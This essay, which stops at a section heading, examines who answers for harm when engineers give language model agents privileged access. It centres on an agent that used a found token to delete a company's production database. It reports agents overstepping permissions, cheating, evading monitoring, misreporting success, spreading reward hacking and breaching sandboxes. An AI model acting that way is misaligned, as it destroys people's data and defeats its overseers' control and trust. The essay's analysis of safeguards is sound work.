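# The responsibility of software engineers who give language models privileged access to other systems

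## What it means to give a language model access to other systems

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. By itself, it can describe how to delete a file or pay an invoice, but it can't do either. Software engineers make such actions possible by connecting the model to other systems, such as a database, a cloud account, an email service or a payment system. Many of these connections give the model privileged access, which is permission to take actions that can cause serious or irreversible harm. Examples include deleting records, moving money and changing a live service.

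When a language model's connection to another system goes wrong, people tend to confuse the questions of who is to blame, who must explain what happened and help repair it, and who must pay. Someone who did nothing wrong can still have a duty to explain and help with the repair. The answers to these questions depend on how the connection works and who set it up.

### How a model comes to act

Engineers call a language model with access to other systems an agent. The word was vague for years. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) recalls crowdsourcing 211 definitions before settling on the one he now uses, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function or service the agent can call. It may be as narrow as a weather lookup or as broad as a shell, a command line that can run almost any program on a computer.

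Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a test website rejects logins. The loop then runs like this:

1. The surrounding software sends the model the task, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs it takes.
2. The model replies with a structured request. It names a tool (the shell, say) and supplies the input, here a command that prints the website's configuration file.
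3. The software runs the command. If the command has to reach another company's system, it carries a credential: a key, token or password that proves to that system that the sender has permission.
4. The software adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which replies with another request or a final answer.

The last three steps repeat until the model stops requesting tools or the software reaches a limit.

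Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for engineers who build on the company's Claude models, says that "the model never runs anything on its own." Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, but in the great majority of cases the engineer's software runs the tool. So a harmful action by an agent has to pass through ordinary software that somebody could have written to refuse it. The model receives only a tool's description and results, not its code, and has no information about what a command will affect unless an earlier result revealed it.

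Ordinary automation has run commands with stored credentials for decades, but a language model agent also chooses which command to run next. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, points out that an agent's path can vary from one run to the next and that failures can span both the model's decisions and the tools. A deployment script that worked yesterday will probably do the same thing today, but an engineer can't assume that of an agent, because its next step depends on the text it has just read, including any that an attacker planted there (prompt injection).

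### What the engineer decides

An agent with a tool that only lists bookings can't use that tool for anything else, whatever the model requests. With a shell, the agent can usually read any file and start any program that the logged-in person could, and it can use any credentials it finds in those files. An engineer who gives an agent a shell therefore also gives it a good deal of access that isn't on any list of permissions.

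Credentials also differ in how much they can reach. Railway's *Public API* lists several types offered by Railway, a company that hosts servers and databases for other firms. An account token reaches everything its owner has on Railway. A workspace token reaches a single workspace, typically a team's, and a project token reaches one environment within one project. An environment is a separate copy of a system, such as the staging environment, where engineers test changes, or the production environment, which customers use. Security engineers have a rule for choosing among these tokens, called least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions its task needs.

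Restricting where a token works doesn't necessarily restrict what it can do there. In *Project Token Can't Rename Volumes*, a post on Railway's forum, the customer 0xsikipon reports that even the narrow project token can create and delete volumes, the storage units that hold a database, though it can't rename them.

Software for running agents can ask a person for consent before an action, and the engineer usually decides how often. In Cursor, a popular coding tool with a built-in agent, commands run without confirmation only when a setting named Auto-Run is on, according to a support reply in the forum thread *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*. The reply adds that Cursor's built-in protection against deleting files does not cover deletions through the shell. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* describes a newer mode that runs commands on a pre-approved list immediately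 and, where possible, runs others in a sandbox, which restricts their access to files and the network. The rest go to a second language model, which can allow the command, try another approach or ask a person. Cursor advertises "fewer interruptions", which save time but also give people fewer chances to refuse an action.

Finally, engineers can decide how much of an agent's work they will be able to undo. For example, a service can wait two days before carrying out a deletion, or a company can keep a copy of its data where none of the agent's credentials work. Both measures reduce the harm a mistake causes, no matter who made it, though they don't make mistakes less likely.

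### The parties

Different parties make these choices. The model developer trains the model and shapes how it tends to behave. The tool vendor sells the agent software built around the model, writes its standing instructions and designs the approval settings. The infrastructure provider runs the servers and storage, and determines which credentials exist, what each can do and whether a deletion is final. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and decides what it may access.

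Within the deployer, an individual engineer typically makes the connection by creating the token, saving it in a file and choosing the approval setting. The user gives the agent its tasks, and may be the same engineer or a clerk or customer who has never seen the settings. Third parties are people the agent harms who did not build it, deploy it or choose to use it. In a small company one person can fill several of these roles, as was the case at PocketOS.

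### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent deleted its production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Crane, posted on X the next day. At the time, he believed that months of data were gone and was furious with two of his suppliers, so his account needs checking against *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab's reply for Railway, which hosted the database. The two accounts agree on most details of how the deletion happened.

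Crane had a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model, on a routine task in the staging environment. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent a single request to Railway's API (the interface through which programs give Railway instructions) that deleted the production volume. By Crane's count, this took nine seconds. He told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was at his computer when his phone began filling with texts because systems were going down.

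The agent destroyed production data while working on a staging task. According to the text it generated afterwards, it had guessed that the deletion would stay within staging. Aquino adds that the volume had the same name in both environments. The command that Crane published identifies the volume by an ID and doesn't mention an environment, so the request itself would not have exposed the error.

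Railway kept a volume's backups with the volume, so the backups appeared to be gone too. By February 2026, the caveats in Railway's *Backups* included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy Crane could get was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the people who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

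#### Who had set which permission

PocketOS created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services, and left it in a file the agent could read. Crane writes that nothing in Railway's process warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that he would never have stored it had he known. He also claims that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource.

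Part of that is wrong, because a January 2026 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already describes project tokens that work in only one environment, and tells customers not to share account-wide tokens with anyone. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS's token was account-wide, the broadest available. But he concedes that the process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick" and that the easiest route produced a token with more access than the work required.

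Crane seems to have been right about limits by operation. If 0xsikipon's report is accurate and was true in April, a project token for the production environment could also have deleted the production volume. The web addresses of a live service would presumably belong to production, so the narrower token might not have prevented the deletion.

Railway alone was responsible for the deletion being final. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to cancel, but a deletion through the API took effect immediately. Railway treated the agent's request like any other with a valid token. It has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API.

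Crane complains at length that Railway didn't ask for confirmation, but neither he nor Abdelwahab mentions which approval setting was on in Cursor. If the forum reply about Auto-Run describes the version Crane used, then either Auto-Run was on or somebody approved the command. The omission matters because the approval setting was the safeguard closest to the person at the keyboard.

#### What the agent had been told

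Crane asked the agent to explain what it had done and published its answer as a confession. The answer repeats a profane instruction never to guess and cites a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requests them. Crane says the rules are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and those of his own project.

The only specific prohibition in the published text is about commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the prohibition covers the deletion only in spirit. None of the quoted lines barred the agent from accessing Railway. The rule against guessing did apply, as far as such a general rule can.

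The confession also deserves some caution because the model generated it after the fact, in response to a demand for an explanation. It is decent evidence of which rules the agent had been given, but much weaker evidence of why the agent acted as it did. Crane concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and the sequence of events supports this, since the token worked regardless of the rules.

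#### Whether the data came back

The company very probably recovered all of its data. Leib (2026) reported in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes from when they made contact, while SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026) gives the time as about an hour. Railway turned out to keep off-site disaster backups whether or not a customer had set up any, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable on screen. He writes that the customer has "all their data" again, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

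The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* differs from the other accounts in reporting that a three-month gap in the data remained. That seems to be an outdated detail from Crane's Saturday post, written when he had only the old backup. Even if the missing data was later recovered, the rental firms did a Saturday's business without their records.

Other reports misidentify the companies and systems involved. Mallett (2026) says in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that Anthropic operates Cursor, and Leib calls Cursor Railway's code editor. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* correctly names Anysphere as Cursor's creator. Smith (2026), writing months after the deletion in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds Also*, says the agent found an AWS key, a credential for Amazon's cloud, but the published command went to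 Railway with a Railway token. These errors matter more than most because each attributes a decision to a party that didn't make it. If Anthropic had run Cursor, for example, the model developer would also have designed the approval settings.

Even a careful list of the parties to an incident can leave some out. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists Cursor, Anysphere and Anthropic as developers, PocketOS and Crane as deployers, and PocketOS, its customers and car rental businesses as harmed parties. It lists Railway's systems as "implicated" but gives Railway itself no role, even though Railway alone decided that a deletion through the API would be immediate. It also omits the people who were waiting for their rental cars.

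Crane was the founder, the engineer and the user. Information Age quotes his reply to critics who thought he had given the agent too much access: "Didn't give it access, it found it". Whether leaving a working token within an agent's reach counts as giving it access is part of a larger dispute over blame. The rental firms had at least chosen PocketOS as a supplier, but their customers had only rented a car and had no say over the token, the approval setting or the missing delay. The question is what care each of these parties owed, and to whom.

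## Whether an engineer can answer for what a model does

When Crane told his critics that the agent had found its own access, he denied one kind of responsibility but not the others. English has one word for all of them, so people who argue about agents often misunderstand each other.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four senses of "responsible" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), using the story of a sea captain who drinks throughout a voyage and loses his ship.

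- Role responsibility consists of the duties that come with a position. The captain is responsible for his passengers' safety, and an engineer who runs a company's servers is responsible for their backups, even on days when nothing goes wrong.
- Causal responsibility means having brought something about. The captain was responsible for the loss of the ship in this sense, but so were the winter storms he blamed for it. Storms and language models can both be causes.
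- Liability responsibility means being open to blame, to punishment or to a demand for payment. One court convicts Hart's captain of negligence, and another makes him pay for the lives and property lost.
- Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what one is doing and to control one's conduct. Some people thought the captain insane, but his doctors disagreed.

The agent at PocketOS caused the deletion, but that doesn't mean anyone can sensibly blame it. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) argues that present systems have no intentions, no sensitivity to moral reasons and no wish to be one sort of person rather than another, and that most theories of responsibility require at least one of these. Blaming such a system would be pointless. Thomas Hellström suggests that robots retrained by reward and penalty might respond to something like praise and blame, but Goetze replies that this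 is closer to retraining a badly raised dog. Whichever of them is right, the person harmed still needs someone who can explain the harm and repair it, so responsibility has to be sought among the people who built, connected and used the system.

### What blame requires

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists three conditions that most accounts of moral responsibility share:

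1. The person's action contributed causally to the outcome, and the person had some control over it.
2. The person knew about the possible consequences and was able to consider them.
3. The person was free to act otherwise.

Goetze adds that someone who did not know harm could result still meets the condition about knowledge if they should have known, which matters a great deal for engineers.

An engineer who saves a powerful token in a file usually helps cause what an agent later does with it. Other people contribute as well, which makes it hard to divide the blame (philosophers call this the problem of many hands). The engineer could usually have done otherwise, for example by creating a narrower token or keeping it somewhere else. An engineer whose manager insists on broad access is less free, but usually still has some choice. Engineers have the most room to dispute foresight, because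 they often had no idea the agent would do what it did.

### Matthias's argument

The best-known argument that this excuse covers everybody is in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004). It begins with ordinary machines. A manufacturer specifies, usually in an operating manual, what a machine will do in normal use. A person who runs the machine as the manual directs accepts responsibility for the results, but if the machine departs from its specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. Matthias's explanation is that the manual lets the operator predict and therefore control the machine, and a defect takes that control away.

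For a machine that learns, nobody can write a complete manual. The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if that person could predict and control it well enough.
2. The makers and operators of learning machines increasingly cannot.
3. So there is a growing class of machine actions for which it is not just to hold anyone responsible.

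Matthias calls these cases the responsibility gap. He adds that society won't close the gap by giving up the machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

Most of the paper defends the claim that makers lose control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct each one. In a neural network, the knowledge is spread over a large table of numbers that no one can read directly, so testing is the only way to find out what the network will do. A machine that learns by trial and error while in service has to make errors to improve. An agent may also act where its maker can't see it, and the maker may hear of a fault too late to intervene. In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the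 elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory and that nobody could have predicted this particular wait.

Matthias's argument applies fairly well to language models. Unlike the elevator, most models do not keep learning after delivery and stay fixed until the next version. But Matthias expected the influence of a machine's surroundings to grow as its maker's influence shrank, and that is at least as true of an agent acting on error messages and web pages as it is of an elevator. The engineer who connects a model to a database also knows less about the model than Matthias's programmer knows about the elevator, because somebody else trained the model.

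Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together, but his argument is about blame and leaves open who must explain and who must pay.

### Tracing harm back to the grant of access

A drunk driver may have no real control over the car at the moment it hits someone. People still blame the driver because he had control earlier, when he chose to drink and then to drive home. Philosophers call this tracing. By the same reasoning, an engineer can be responsible for an agent's action without controlling it at the time, if the engineer controlled the decision that made the action possible.

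Matthias anticipates something like this in a footnote, where he allows that an elevator manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators if the manual did not properly advertise their dangers. He sets this aside as "a different point" and adds that the manufacturer may have had no safe alternative to sell. Neither remark helps an engineer much. The decision about access is the engineer's main contribution to what happens, so it can hardly be a side issue. Safer alternatives also usually exist, such as a read-only token or a copy of the data. A manufacturer can't make an adaptive elevator without letting it adapt, but an agent doesn't need to be able to delete the production database in order to repair a login page.

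Goetze doubts that tracing works for autonomous systems, because large teams build them and organisations deploy them in complicated ways, so no individual's decision stands out. This makes it hard to blame the designers, who may be hundreds of people working years before the harm. A grant of access is easier to trace, because someone created the token and set its permissions on a specific day.

A harder problem for tracing is that the engineer may also have been ignorant at the earlier moment. In Goetze's summary, Michael Zimmerman holds that ignorance excuses a person unless it results from an earlier act that the person knew was wrong. Drunk drivers generally know they shouldn't be driving, but Crane writes that nothing warned him that a token for managing web addresses could delete storage. If so, he may not have knowingly done anything wrong. George Sher's less forgiving view is that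 a person can be responsible without ever being aware of doing wrong, as long as the ignorance came from the beliefs, desires and dispositions that make them who they are. A settled habit of not checking what tokens permit might be one such disposition.

On Zimmerman's view, much carelessness is blameless, since careless people often don't notice what they are neglecting. That seems too generous. The ordinary standard, that a person should have known, is closer to how people judge a nurse who doesn't read the label on a bottle. Applying that standard to an engineer requires some account of what the engineer should have known.

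Being responsible for a risk is also different from being responsible for the harm that results. Two engineers may leave the same token in similar files, and only one of them loses a database. Tracing responsibility back to that earlier choice is enough to show that both were careless. Whether the unlucky one deserves more blame is the problem of moral luck, which matters most when someone has to pay for the damage.

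### The exact act and the kind of act

Nobody could have predicted every detail of the PocketOS deletion, and Matthias is right that nobody has foresight in that sense. But people don't demand that much foresight from the users of other dangerous things, and neither does Matthias. He writes that someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is fully responsible. Knowing that candles set fire to things was enough, even though that person didn't foresee which curtain would catch fire, or when.

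Matthias could answer that, unlike with a candle, nobody knows the range of things a learning machine can do. That was a fair point in 2004. Whether it is still fair for language model agents depends on what people have learned about them since.

Whether a harm was foreseeable also depends on how broadly one describes it. A critic can make any harm seem foreseeable by describing it as "the agent does something harmful", and a defender can make it seem unforeseeable by describing it as "the agent deletes this volume at this moment". A fairer description includes only the detail an engineer would need to choose a precaution. "An agent comes across a credential and uses it for something nobody asked for" is detailed enough, because it tells the engineer to keep credentials where the agent can't read them. Knowing the hour and the name of the volume would add nothing useful. "Something harmful"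 is too broad, because the only precaution it suggests is not using agents.

Matthias also rejects statistical foresight. If 97% of elevators run close to their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". He is right if the question is whether somebody could have prevented one specific error. But an engineer deciding what an agent may access has to ask how often the agent is likely to misbehave and how much damage it could do. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 1% of its tasks and carries out 20 tasks a day. The engineer cannot predict which task it will be, but should expect misbehaviour about once every five days, and that is enough information to plan with.

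What counts as foreseeable also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Friedman's discussion of a programmer who released a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) when worms were still a novelty. It multiplied much faster than he had expected, and Friedman asked whether he had been negligent if he couldn't have anticipated this. The same excuse would fail today because programmers know what worms do. The excuse that an agent's behaviour came as a surprise is becoming less acceptable in the same way.

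### What engineers could know by the end of 2026

Early in December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published it for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that scores ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, and the four models whose weights anyone can download scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

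Cheating here includes crossing a boundary that the agent should not cross, as well as manipulating a score. In one run that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. This closely resembles what happened at PocketOS.

These figures are rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, and 25 invented scenarios may not resemble a given engineer's work. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. Even so, no plausible correction would reduce the risk to zero. If every run carried an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55%. At 4.1%, it would be over 98%. Because the rates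 differ between models, an engineer who can choose the model can now also be careless in making that choice.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. One deleted a test it couldn't convert, then announced that it had converted the set. An engineer who relies on the agent's own report to find out whether something went wrong will therefore miss some serious cases.

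A much larger collection, Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, holds 3,607 complaints that users posted in public. Of these, 622 are labelled as destructive actions, 237 as unauthorised access and 49 as misuse of credentials. Nobody has verified the complaints, a language model sorted them, and there is no count of sessions that went well, so the collection can't show how often such events happen. It does show that they are common knowledge. Nearly four in five of the reports describe negligible or minor harm, and 121 describe irreversible or critical harm. The severity of a case must depend heavily on what the agent could reach, which the engineer decides.

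#### Instructions and other agents

An engineer can reduce an agent's misbehaviour by instructing it to behave, but can't rely on instructions to prevent it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises at the security firm Dreadnode under three sets of instructions. The strictest set listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. Stronger instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the strictest set, and the instructions increased cheating in four models.

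Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also runs hacking tests, and counts any action outside the permitted scope as cheating. It did not specifically prompt any model to cheat. The Decoder reports that every model in the study tried to cheat anyway, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions before carrying them out. Models are probably more likely to cheat in hacking tests than in office work, but the results still support Crane's conclusion that written rules guide an agent without restraining it. An engineer can no longer claim to be surprised when an agent breaks them.

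Running several agents together can also change how likely each one is to cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat succeed, and 34% cheated even when an AI reviewer had visibly rejected the teammate's cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

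This is the best recent evidence for Matthias's view. An engineer who carefully tests an agent alone may learn very little about how it will behave when it shares a workspace with other agents. But Vaid has now published this effect, so the engineer can foresee that the earlier test will be misleading.

#### Incidents at the model developers

The companies that train the models have also had incidents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one from July 2026, when about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another communicated during a test, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI has also publicly described earlier incidents from training and a later one in which its own infrastructure was compromised.

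The incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) are more relevant to an ordinary engineer, because they began with an ordinary mistake. In a series of security tests, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. On four occasions, a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. In its first disclosure, Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with the partner that ran the test environment. So a leading model developer and a specialist contractor were both wrong about what their agents could reach. An engineer at a small company who feels sure that an agent is confined to staging is probably overconfident.

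Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in its system cards, the reports it publishes about its models. The post also mentions that UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. UK AISI had intended the access but not the actions, whereas Anthropic had intended neither in the other incidents. Crane makes a similar distinction between giving an agent access and letting it find some. In both cases, though, someone was able to check the connection beforehand.

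Most of these measurements appeared after the PocketOS deletion, so it would be unfair to judge Crane by them. One of Anthropic's four incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind his agent, but Anthropic didn't discover the January 2026 incident until August. In April, an engineer could find many complaints, going back to at least the start of 2025, that agents had destroyed things. Those complaints were enough to foresee the kind of act, but not how often to expect it. An engineer who sets up an agent in December also has the measurements to judge how often.

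### Two engineers

Suppose two engineers work for companies that run booking systems for medical clinics, and each sets an agent to work in December 2026.

The first engineer keeps a token that controls the company's entire cloud account in a settings file on her laptop, where the agent has shell access. She asks the agent to find out why a test page is slow. The agent reads the file, uses the token and deletes the live appointment database. When patients arrive the next morning, the clinic has no record of their appointments.

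She helped cause the deletion, since the agent needed the token. She was free to keep it elsewhere or to create a weaker one. She didn't foresee the deletion, but she should have foreseen that an agent might use any credentials it could read. So she meets the conditions for blame, whether or not anyone can explain why the agent chose that step. She isn't excused because the agent found the token itself, since with a shell on the same machine it could read the file as easily as if she had pasted the contents into the task. But the fact that it had to find the token does show that she was careless rather than reckless. Her blame could be reduced further by other facts, for example if the provider's website steered people towards the broadest token, as Abdelwahab more or less concedes that Railway's did.

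The second engineer gives his agent a token that can only read a copy of the booking data. He runs the agent in a sandbox without internet access, checks that the sandbox works, keeps backups under an account the agent has no credentials for, and looks through the logs every day. The agent gets past these limits through a previously unknown flaw and alters patients' records in the live system before he stops it.

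He too contributed causally and could have acted differently, if only by not using an agent. He even foresaw that agents sometimes overstep their limits, so he set this one's limits with great care. But no precaution that he knew of, or should have known of, would have stopped this. Foreseeing a danger isn't enough to make someone blameworthy if they took reasonable care to guard against it, though how much care is reasonable is a hard question. His excuse applies only until someone publishes the flaw. The next engineer to leave it open after that is in much the same position as the woman with the settings file.

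If the makers of the sandbox were careful too, then nobody is to blame for the altered records, and Matthias's gap is real. But it is far smaller than he thought, because it contains only the cases in which everyone took proper care against the kinds of misbehaviour they could know about. Such cases aren't unique to computers. Matthias gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars from Earth and loses it down a hole in a sandstorm. He says that nobody is responsible for the loss and that society bears the cost. *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps: What is the problem?* is more optimistic about such gaps than Matthias is. Some optimism seems right, at least about blame, because a harm for which nobody deserves blame isn't alarming as long as the people harmed don't have to deal with it alone.

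### Owing an answer without being at fault

The patients of the second clinic will still want to know what happened to their records, and someone has to correct them. Several philosophers have argued that a person can owe others an explanation or a correction without having done anything wrong.

In Bernard Williams's classic example, a sober, alert and well-trained lorry driver runs over a child who has dashed into the road. Nobody blames him, but Williams thinks it right for him to feel "agent-regret", which a bystander wouldn't feel. The driver regrets the death as something he did and wants to make amends if he can. In a passage that Goetze quotes, Williams writes that the driver's special relation to the death cannot "be eliminated by the consideration that it was not his fault". Susan Wolf goes further, arguing that the edges of what a person is responsible for are blurred and that it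 is a virtue to accept responsibility for somewhat more than what is clearly one's fault.

Goetze applies these ideas to computing, starting with an example from family life. Suppose a child at a dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents didn't do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze calls this relation moral entanglement. A person is morally entangled with another person, an animal or a machine when it is unclear where the person's agency ends and the other's behaviour begins. Entanglement gives the person a reason to take on some of the duties of someone at fault. The reason is stronger the more central the connection is to who the person is, and when it is strong enough,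 it becomes an obligation.

Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data and the goals and judge when the training is finished. Goetze also includes the people who deploy a system, since deployment determines what inputs it receives. An engineer who connects somebody else's model makes none of the training decisions, but choosing an agent's tools shapes its behaviour at least as much as determining its inputs does. When harm results, entangled engineers should apologise, explain what happened, compensate people if possible and change the system to prevent it from happening again.

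As a description of how decent people behave, this is convincing. As a theory of what they owe, it has some weak points.

Goetze ties the strength of an engineer's duty to the engineer's identity. An engineer who takes great pride in the work would then owe more than a colleague who sees it as a way to pay the rent, even if the two had set up identical agents. That seems wrong, because a patient's claim to an explanation can't depend on how the engineer feels about being an engineer. Goetze also argues that computing professionals are best placed to anticipate and correct harm, which doesn't depend on anyone's self-image. But Goetze criticises professional codes for relying on much the same argument, because being able to help doesn't by itself explain why the engineer should have to.

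The appeal to blurred edges is also a problem. Goetze explains the lorry driver's case by his uncertainty about what he might have done differently. If an inquiry showed that no driver could have stopped in time, that uncertainty would disappear, and the entanglement should then weaken or vanish. On Williams's account, which seems better, the entanglement remains because the driver is still the one who ran over the child. This account also fits the second engineer, who may know for certain that he made no mistake.

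It is also unclear whether the patients can demand an answer or can only hope for one. Wolf describes a virtue, and someone who falls short of a virtue doesn't necessarily wrong anybody. Goetze goes further and claims that people may demand these responses if at least some of them are obligations, but much depends on whether any are. Treating them as obligations could be unfair, because a blameless engineer who has to apologise, feel bad and pay compensation, just as a blameworthy one would, gains little from being found blameless.

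These difficulties ease if we ask less of the engineer than Goetze does and base it on the grant of access. The second engineer chose to give an agent power over systems that other people depend on, for his company's benefit and without asking the patients. It is fair to expect someone who makes that choice, whether or not it was careless, to explain afterwards what the agent could reach and what it did, and to help put things right. The harm traces back to his decision even though he is not to blame for it. He need not feel guilty, and the question of compensation remains open. Other people still have duties of their own, since he can't explain how a vendor designed the sandbox.

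An engineer can usually give an account of what a model did, even if nobody understands its inner workings. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overreached and deceived, and five in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none of these cases did the agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the evidence from its logs, so anyone who kept and read the logs could reconstruct what had happened. After its own incidents, Anthropic notified the affected organisations and searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. An earlier, narrower search had missed one. An engineer without logs can't give this kind of account, so he has to arrange to keep them when he sets up the agent.

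## What the codes of ethics ask, and whether they bind

Granting access brings several duties besides keeping logs, and the computing profession wrote most of them down before language model agents existed. The *ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (Association for Computing Machinery [ACM], 2018) replaced a 1992 version and covers everyone who works in computing. The *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* (ACM/IEEE-CS, 1999), which ACM wrote with the IEEE Computer Society, is more specific. IEEE, the largest association of electrical and electronics engineers, also has its own short code for engineers of every kind.

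Suppose a mail-order pharmacy has an agent that answers customers' emails and can look up customer records but not change them. A manager asks an engineer to give it write access to the customer database so that it can correct addresses by itself. This could save a clerk two hours a day, but a mistake could send someone's medicine to a stranger's house or overwrite records that nobody can reconstruct. An outsider could also send an email designed to make the agent change another customer's address.

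### Avoiding harm and undoing it

Clause 1.2 of the ACM Code requires professionals to avoid harm, which the Code defines to include the unjustified destruction or disclosure of information. Losing the address records would therefore count as harm even if every parcel still arrived. The engineer must first consider everyone the decision affects, including customers who have never heard of the agent.

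The clause also covers people who meant well and were only doing their assigned work. If they cause harm without intending it, "those responsible" have to undo it or reduce it as far as they can. ACM doesn't specify which of Hart's senses of "responsible" it means. The phrase more naturally means anyone who helped cause the harm, because the guidance presents this duty in the context of well-intended work and doesn't mention carelessness. On that reading, the Code supports the view that an engineer who grants access owes help with repairs even without being to blame. If the phrase meant only people at fault, an engineer who had taken every reasonable precaution would owe the customers nothing.

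This duty also affects the original decision, because the pharmacy can't restore addresses it hasn't kept. An engineer who gives an agent write access to a table with no backups or change history makes it impossible to do what clause 1.2 will later require.

Professionals must also follow generally accepted best practices unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. For agents, those practices are mostly security rules such as least privilege. A deadline isn't an ethical reason, and neither are the clerk's two hours. Under the same clause, professionals should carefully analyse a system's emergent properties, meaning behaviour that appears only when its parts work together, such as the cheating that spread between Vaid's agents.

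### Secure design

Clause 2.9 makes security a primary consideration in design. Engineers have to protect systems against accidental misuse as well as attacks, and keep monitoring them after launch. General write access to the pharmacy's database is hard to reconcile with this clause. The engineer could instead write a tool that changes one customer's address, records the old one and can run at most 50 times a day. The agent might still change the wrong address, but it couldn't empty the table.

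Clause 2.9 of the ACM code also calls for security features to be easy to use, because people misuse or avoid confusing ones. The clause applies to companies that issue credentials at least as much as to the engineers who store them. Abdelwahab came close to admitting that Railway had fallen short of it when he conceded that the company's process didn't make it obvious which token to pick.

Clause 2.8 is relevant to Crane's remark that his agent found its own access. It permits a professional to enter someone else's system only with a reasonable belief that the owner would authorise it, or for the public good. An employee who found a token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume would probably violate this clause. An agent can't violate a code of ethics, so the engineer who sets up the agent has to prevent it from doing what the code would forbid a colleague to do.

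Clause 3.7 concerns systems that have become part of society's infrastructure, and applies mainly to the leaders of the organisations that develop them. A prescription system that every pharmacy in a country relied on would qualify, but one pharmacy's address list hardly would. Leaders have to monitor how much people depend on such a system, because their duties change as dependence grows. The clause also gives computing professionals a duty to make sure that somebody develops standards of care where no appropriate ones exist.

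### Competence and evidence of safety

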